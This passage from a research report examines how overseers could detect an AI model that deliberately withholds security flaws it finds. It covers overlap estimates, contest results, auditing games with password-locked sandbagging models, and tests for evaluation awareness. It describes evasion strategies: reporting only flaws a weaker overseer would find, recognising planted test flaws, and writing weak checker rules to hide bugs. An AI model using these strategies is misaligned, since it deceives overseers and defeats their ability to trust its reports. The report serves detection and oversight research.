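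The remaining error is easy to trace because the total number of flaws is known. The systems found 94 percent of the flaws on the fuzzer's list but only 76 percent of the others, presumably because they ran fuzzers of their own, which made the same flaws easy to find. The researchers also gave the separate fuzzer help that it would not have in a real search. They ran it only through entry points that led to a planted flaw and combined its finds from three attempts.

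### Shortfalls that nobody intended

The teams competed for a first prize of $4 million, so they had a strong reason to report what their systems found. Yet several of the results would look suspicious to an overseer checking for withheld effort.

Trail of Bits' system found 28 of the 54 planted flaws released in the first three phases, a recall of 52 percent, and none of the nine released later. A working system with that recall would miss nine similar flaws in a row about once in 700 attempts. A test for a shortfall would correctly flag these misses, but they happened because the system had stopped. Lacrosse's system submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw, then crashed.

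A software fault made Team Atlanta's winning system unavailable for every POI task, and its results therefore look more like selective withholding. The system found 43 of the 56 planted flaws outside POI and none of the seven inside it, although several other systems found flaws there. A system that deliberately withheld the flaws in one project would produce the same list.

Some systems found valid flaws but unintentionally left them off their lists. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux distributions, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded inputs that would have triggered the crash. Five flaws in the program shadowsocks were in the same function and differed only by line number, so software that removes duplicate reports merged them.

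Using a weaker searcher to set a minimum would also have caused false alarms. The fuzzer found 34 flaws, more than four of the seven finalists did. An overseer who expected a sophisticated AI system to find at least as many as an ordinary tool would have accused all four of underperforming, when they fell short mostly because of engineering problems. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a system that applied the basic techniques reliably would have ranked among the top three.

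Activity logs made the largest failures easy to explain, since a system that sends no messages for days has evidently stopped. But the researchers usually could not determine why a system had missed a particular flaw, because teams uploaded only some of their logs and each system ran many tools at once. Telling withheld effort from a malfunction requires arranging for complete logs before the search starts.

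The crashes also distort the overlap. Three of the seven systems had stopped before the last phase, so more systems searched for flaws released early than for flaws released late. This makes the early flaws more likely to appear on several lists, as if they were easier to find, and lowers the estimate.

### The same bugs from many people

Duplicate findings have also become common outside contests. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau said that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to about ten a week over the following year, and the increase was worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that two people now report the same bug every day, having found it with similar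 or slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, later called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (TechRadar, *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*).

Duplicates alone do not prove that the searches are dependent. If reports fell on bugs at random, the number of matching pairs would grow with the square of the number of reports. An increase from ten reports a week to fifty would then produce 25 times as many matches, even if the reporters used unrelated tools. Volume could therefore explain part of the change Tarreau described. Torvalds' explanation would account for duplicates beyond those expected from volume, because people using the same tool will keep finding the bugs it finds easily.

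Frequent duplicates mean that few bugs are left if searches are independent, but if everyone uses the same tool, they mean only that few bugs are left that the tool can find. The kernel's reports aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. The set of bugs also isn't fixed, since maintainers often have to reply that they fixed the reported bug a week or a month ago.

### Blind spots that differ between models

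A small experiment in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) compared models from different developers. Calboreanu planted five defects in four files of instructions, about 114 lines in total, for a fictional team of AI agents. The defects were inconsistencies, such as two files using different names for the same piece of data. Four models each searched the files three times with the same checklist.

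| Model | Run 1–3 total, of 15 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | Mismatched data names, once |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | Outdated reference to a ticket system, every time |

Repeating a search with the same model can be misleading. Every Grok run found the same four defects, so comparing two of them gives an estimate of 4 × 4/4, or four, which wrongly suggests that none were missed. Comparing Grok with Gemini gives 4 × 5/4, or five, which is correct. One Claude run also missed a defect, but another Claude run found it.

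Grok made the same omission three times, which is unlikely to be bad luck but is as consistent with a lack of ability as with a decision not to report.

Calboreanu considers the results direct evidence against the idea that models share blind spots, at least for these files. No two models missed the same defect among the five, but the models made 56 of the 60 possible detections, which left only four misses to compare. Harder material might show a different pattern. A smaller Gemini model missed the mismatched names in every run, so including it would have shown a weakness shared with Claude.

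Studies with many more models and questions have found considerable similarity in models' errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across developers.

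Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), finding that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree simply because they are both right.

Both studies used questions with known answers, and most of their models are now far behind the best. Choosing the same wrong answer also differs from overlooking the same flaw. Two models might both miss a flaw because they share a weakness from training, or because the flaw is hard for any reader, as may have happened with a few of the modules in RTLReviewBench. Either cause makes an overlap estimate of the total too low, but the remedies differ. Adding a model from another developer may help with a shared weakness, while a flaw that is hard for every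 reader requires a method that does not depend on reading.

### A second list from a different method

Changing how a model searches can reveal flaws that repeating the same search would miss. In the study's main part, Calboreanu had Claude audit the 7,152 lines of instructions for a real system in nine rounds, with repairs after each. The first two rounds found 15 and eight defects. From those counts, the removal method described earlier would estimate a total of 15²/(15 − 8), or about 32, but the nine rounds found 51. All five cases in which two files specified different formats for shared data were found in the fourth round or later, after Claude had begun comparing such files side by side. The repairs may have introduced some of the other defects found late.

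Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, compared an AI reviewer with symbolic execution, which does not read code as a language model does. Symbolic execution runs a function on symbols that stand for any possible input. A constraint solver then looks for an input that would crash the function or break a stated rule about its result. People usually have to write the rules, as well as stand-ins for outside systems such as databases. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 do this work for 5,406 functions in 11 popular web applications, then ran the symbolic execution tool CrossHair on the result.

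For comparison, the same model reviewed the same files in separate sessions without CrossHair. The review found 1,824 bugs, counting each faulty function once. CrossHair found only 221, but the review missed 73 of these, or a third. Most of the missed bugs were crashes on unusual inputs. In the chat application Zulip, for example, a new password could be any length, but the library that checked its strength failed on anything over 100 characters. A reviewer can easily miss such a case because a long password looks harmless.

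The two lists share 148 bugs, which gives an estimated total of 1,824 × 221/148, or about 2,700. Together they contain 1,897 bugs, so the estimate implies that there are about 800 more that neither method found.

The study also provides a third list, the 981 faulty functions that the model noted while writing rules for CrossHair. Comparing this list and the review's findings with CrossHair's list shows how closely two searches by one model are linked. While writing rules, the model had noted 84 percent of the 148 CrossHair bugs that the review found, but only 38 percent of the 73 that the review missed. Both searches tended to overlook the same bugs, even though the tasks differed and the sessions were separate.

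The choice of lists therefore has a large effect on the estimate.

| Lists compared | Shared bugs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI review (1,824) and AI rule-writing (981) | 714 | 2,500 |
| AI review (1,824) and CrossHair (221) | 148 | 2,700 |
| AI review (1,824) and CrossHair bugs the rule-writer had not noted (69) | 24 | 5,200 |
| All three, with the log-linear formula | – | 5,800 |

The two AI lists give the lowest figure, as expected, because they are dependent. The third row is probably too high, because it leaves out every CrossHair bug that the model had already spotted once and so measures the review on unusually hard cases. The last row allows for dependence between each pair of lists, but it relies on an assumption in the log-linear formula that can't be tested. The number missing from all three lists could also be anywhere from about 1,900 to 7,100 through chance alone.

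Errors in the lists add to the uncertainty. The researchers counted two methods as agreeing whenever both reported a bug in the same function, without checking that it was the same bug. Any false matches would make the estimates too low. But when one of the researchers reviewed samples from both methods, without knowing which method had reported each bug, he or she judged only about 70 percent of the bugs to be real. If the same share of the matched bugs was real, the estimate of 2,700 would fall to about 1,900.

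The methods also tend to find different kinds of bugs, which tends to make the estimate too high. More than half of the review's confirmed bugs produced a wrong result, while CrossHair mostly found crashes. Some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so 2,700 should be treated as rough. The firmest result is that the review left out at least 312 bugs that the other two searches found and that tests reproduced.

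CrossHair's solver cannot deliberately withhold findings, which would make it attractive for checking a model that might. But in this study the same AI model wrote the rules that CrossHair checked and judged the results. A model could hide a bug by writing a rule too weak to catch it. CrossHair also flagged 1,609 functions, and the model dismissed all but 226 as false alarms. Most of these dismissals were probably correct, since the model's imitation of the database allowed situations that could not really occur, but an overseer could not tell from the final list whether the model had also dismissed a few real bugs. To use the solver as a check on a suspect model, engineers would need a different, trusted model to write the rules and judge the findings.

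## Tests on AI models known to hold back

To test whether a method detects withholding, researchers need a model they know is withholding findings. The systems in DARPA's contest were trying to win, and nobody knows whether any model in the other experiments withheld a finding. Confirmed natural cases of withholding are scarce. In 2025 the AI Security Institute searched transcripts of its past tests for models that stated an intention to underperform in their reasoning, and found none. The search would have missed a model that underperformed without writing down its intention.

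Researchers create models known to hold back, often by training them to do badly unless the input contains a particular password. A model's performance with the password shows what it can do, and the drop in performance without it shows how much it holds back.

*Propensities Please* describes a different test, in which experimenters tell a model that it has answered ten questions correctly and that any model with more than ten correct answers will lose some of its capabilities. They then check whether it gets the next question wrong. They use only questions that the model answered correctly without this threat, so a wrong answer is unlikely to be due to inability, although the earlier correct answer may have been a lucky guess.

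### An auditing game with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the institute and its collaborators published in December 2025, tested whether auditors could tell such models from honest ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five models under code names. Cedar held back on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises, while Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest. A blue team of about the same size had to judge how likely each model was to be sandbagging, without knowing how many were sandbagging.

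Under the rules, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. An honest model could score no more than five points below the model it came from. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. It could also compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

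| Model | Truth | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. In its first report, the team called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". The probabilities of sandbagging that the team reported probably overstate how sure it was, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90 percent and every honest model at most 50 percent.

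### Why the auditors suspected honest models

Some of the honest models had odd habits unrelated to sandbagging. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on the science questions suspicious, because a sandbagger might aim for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. The probes also gave false alarms because they reacted to the double negatives.

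Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the blue team was using for comparison, padded to look larger. Because it looked larger, the team expected more from it and became suspicious when it did ordinary things such as repeating a command that had already failed. This is the mistake of setting the expected recall too high, and it led the team to accuse a model that performed just like their honest comparison model.

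The comparison model caused another problem at tic-tac-toe, where it scored 97 percent and beat some much larger models. The blue team gave Maple, which came from one of those larger models, a 90 percent chance of sandbagging on that task. So a weaker model's score is not always a safe minimum for what a stronger one should achieve.

The team also tried sixteen extra system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting them to raise a sandbagger's score more than an honest model's, but honest models often improved as much or more. Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging works no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test of several models using eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to sandbag, falsely confessed on three of them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six.

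The game's results are not enough to tell how often auditors would accuse honest models in general. The blue team accused all three honest models, but with so few models the true rate could be as low as 37 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the red team had picked honest models that would be confusing. In a practice round, where the honest models had no odd habits, the blue team accused none of them and caught one of two sandbaggers.

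### What one correct demonstration recovered

Training helped the blue team most. The team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, then measured how much the suspect improved on other problems of the same kind. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, which persuaded the team that Cedar was sandbagging.

The team ran out of time to do this training for Oak on the hacking exercises. Training after the game raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much Oak had been holding back.

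Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the comparison model gained ten on some of the reasoning puzzles. At tic-tac-toe, most models became nearly perfect after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could replay the game it had seen. So although one demonstration was enough to remove the sandbagging in every case, it was a less reliable way to detect it.

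Taylor, Black and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to the password in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary on their own game. A model with a password performs better when its input changes in a certain way, but so does an honest model for which nobody has yet found the right prompt. For future games, they suggest training the honest models on the tasks beforehand, so that those models have little room to improve. They also suggest requiring that the sandbagging models understand they are underperforming, which Cedar and Oak probably did not.

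Demonstrations for a search task could include only the flaws that engineers already know about. Oak's results suggest that this limit matters, because training it on tasks where it was not underperforming did not improve its hacking score. Demonstrations of known flaws might likewise have no effect on a model that withholds only the flaws its overseers don't know.

### Scores below chance

The below-chance test can detect feigned illness even when a person's true ability is unknown. On fifty questions with two options each, a patient who remembers nothing would get 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 attempts. A score that low is convincing evidence that the patient avoided correct answers, but it is rare even among people who fake an impairment.

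*Below-Chance Blindness*, from April 2026, tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model received 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would score 10 percent. None of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89 percent of the questions. Llama followed the instruction by choosing the fifth or sixth option 58 percent of the time, whatever the question. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was the fifth option.

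Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers. When told to pick the least likely option, they scored as low as 2.4 and 3.0 percent. The instruction to underperform did not lead them to avoid correct answers in this way. Larger models, which the experiment did not test, might interpret that instruction differently. For small models, a sudden preference for certain answer positions would have been a better warning sign than a very low score.

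Neither sign appears in a search task, because the model has no list of options to choose from. Engineers could create a chance level by showing the model pairs of files, one with a planted flaw and one without, and asking which is flawed. A model that always chose the file without the flaw would show that it could tell them apart, but one that answered at random would look the same as a model that couldn't. The model would also recognize from the pairs that it was being tested.

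### Withholding that looks like lower ability

The pattern of misses across easy and hard items may reveal more than the total. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from educational testing for this. It gives each item a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, and sets the chance that the model passes the item at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

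where a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 passes an item of difficulty −1 about 88 percent of the time and one of difficulty 3 about 12 percent of the time. If it fails many easy items and passes many hard ones, its answers fit no level of ability well.

In one experiment on safety tests, which score whether a model refuses harmful requests, models were told to be extremely cautious because they were being evaluated. An alarm for unusual patterns, set to flag 10 percent of ordinary models, caught 90 percent of runs in which the models changed their behaviour on one category of request and 97 percent of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change. It caught only 35 percent of runs in which the models changed their behaviour on every request. Comparing each model with its own earlier ability on 40 items caught 84 percent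 of that last type. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of each type, but they also flag at least as many ordinary models as either check does alone.

Grading planted flaws by difficulty and looking for similar irregularities would not expose a model that withholds the hardest flaws. It would report only the easier ones, as an honest but weaker model would. Comparing the results with the model's earlier record would help only if the model was not withholding flaws then.

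In October 2026, Finke and colleagues reported training models to withhold harder flaws and disclose only those that a weaker overseer would find.

Engineers can check whether their planted flaws would catch a model like this by first having the overseer, or a weaker model standing in for it, search for the flaws. Suppose it finds 17 of the 20. The withholding model would report those too, so only the other three can expose it. If it reports the 17 and omits the three, its recall is 85 percent, above the 80 percent the engineers expected, so an alarm based on the total would not go off. Scoring the three separately is more informative, because an honest model with a 70 percent chance of reporting each one would miss all three less than 3 percent of the time.

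### Whether models recognise tests

Hard planted flaws are useful only if the model does not treat them as a test. As early as 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote that a sentence testers had hidden in a long collection of documents might have been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in twelve models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was asked several questions about where a transcript came from. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may well do better.

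If the scores follow the usual bell curves, this range means the models would correctly sort about 69 to 81 percent of an even mix of transcripts. Suppose a model could tell planted flaws from natural ones with 81 percent accuracy, found 80 percent of each kind, and reported only those it took for planted. It would report about 65 percent of the planted flaws and 15 percent of the natural ones. An alarm based on 20 planted flaws would go off about 40 percent of the time, and one based on 100 about 95 percent of the time. At that accuracy, engineers could still make up for some recognition by planting more flaws.

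The figure for planted flaws could be higher or lower. Li and colleagues tested whether models recognise an entire conversation as a test. A planted flaw in an ordinary scan of real code gives a model much less evidence that it is being tested, since everything around the flaw is genuine. Their transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's model normally sees. They regard direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

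Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who describe recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. But models may recognise a test without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all the models it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity. Other researchers have changed how models behave by altering that activity directly, so the distinction can affect behaviour even when a model never mentions it.

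*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because of how often the model said it was being tested.

For engineers who plant flaws, it is safest to assume that a separate set of test files will probably look like a test to a capable model, and that good behaviour on it may not carry over to ordinary scans. Planting flaws in ordinary scans removes most of the cues that suggest a test, but the model might still recognise the flaws themselves. No published study appears to have measured whether current models can do this.

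### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether planted flaws or overlap estimates can detect underperformance in a model known to withhold findings. Finke and colleagues came closest by measuring recall on known flaws, but they assumed that the overseer already suspected the model.

A trial would need several versions of one model, all able to find the same flaws. One would report every flaw it found, another would leave out a random share, and a third would leave out whatever a weaker overseer would miss. The trial should also include honest versions with innocent handicaps, such as a small budget, strange habits or a high threshold for certainty. In the practice round of the auditing game, the honest models had no such handicaps, and auditors easily avoided false accusations. Taylor and colleagues suggest training the unhandicapped honest version on the task first,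 so that unused ability does not look like withholding.

The code would need natural flaws that the researchers know about and the auditors do not. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) shows how a company might supply them. It used 40 code changes that had introduced confirmed vulnerabilities at one organisation. The vulnerabilities had been found by outside researchers paid for each report, hired penetration testers and the organisation's own engineers. Each group tends to find different kinds of flaw, so a trial should draw on all three. It should use more than 40 flaws, because with only 40, each one changes recall by 2.5 percentage points. It should also repeat each scan, because the same model can find different flaws each time.

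The researchers would grade the planted flaws by whether a trusted weaker model finds them. They would plant at most one per file, because recall usually fell as Pushkar and colleagues added more.

Suppose, for example, that the honest version finds 95 percent of easy flaws and 70 percent of hard ones. The researchers plant 20 of each and raise an alarm if the suspect model reports 16 or fewer of the easy ones or nine or fewer of the hard ones. In the overlap test, the trusted model reports 49 natural flaws, 45 easy and four hard, and the researchers raise an alarm if the suspect model reports 41 or fewer of these. The table gives the chance of an alarm.

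| Version of the model | 20 easy planted flaws only | 20 easy and 20 hard planted flaws | Overlap with trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 1.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Drops a random quarter of its finds | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Withholds all hard flaws | 1.6% | 100% | 19% |
| Withholds hard natural flaws but recognises and reports planted ones | 1.6% | 3.3% | 19% |

The overlap test is better at catching the model that drops a random quarter because it compares more flaws. It also has some chance of catching the model in the last row, since that model cannot evade this test by recognising planted flaws. The chance is small because the trusted model happened to find only four hard flaws. A real trial would show how well these figures hold when flaws share causes, lists contain false reports and models behave less neatly than these do.

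The example also assumes that the auditors know the honest version's recall, but real overseers have no honest version of the model they suspect. The auditors in the trial should therefore estimate the expected recall from the model's earlier record, a trusted model or a retrained copy, and commit to a threshold before they see the results. The researchers would use the honest version only to score the auditors' answers.

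Measuring error rates reliably would require testing many models. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method wrongly flags fewer than one in twenty honest models, researchers would need to test about 60 honest models without flagging any. Scanning more code with the same few models is cheaper, but it mainly shows how the method performs on those models.

The trial could also examine what to do after an alarm. The AI Security Institute's research agenda includes the related open question of how to follow up an ambiguous sign of misbehaviour by testing variations of the same case. For a missed flaw, engineers could rescan the file several times and tell the model in half of the scans that specialists have already searched it thoroughly. A model that withholds flaws its overseer does not know about would have less reason to withhold this one in those scans. If the model then reports the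 flaw much more often, it was able to find the flaw all along. An honest model might also search differently after hearing about the specialists, so the researchers would have to give the honest versions the same message and compare the changes.
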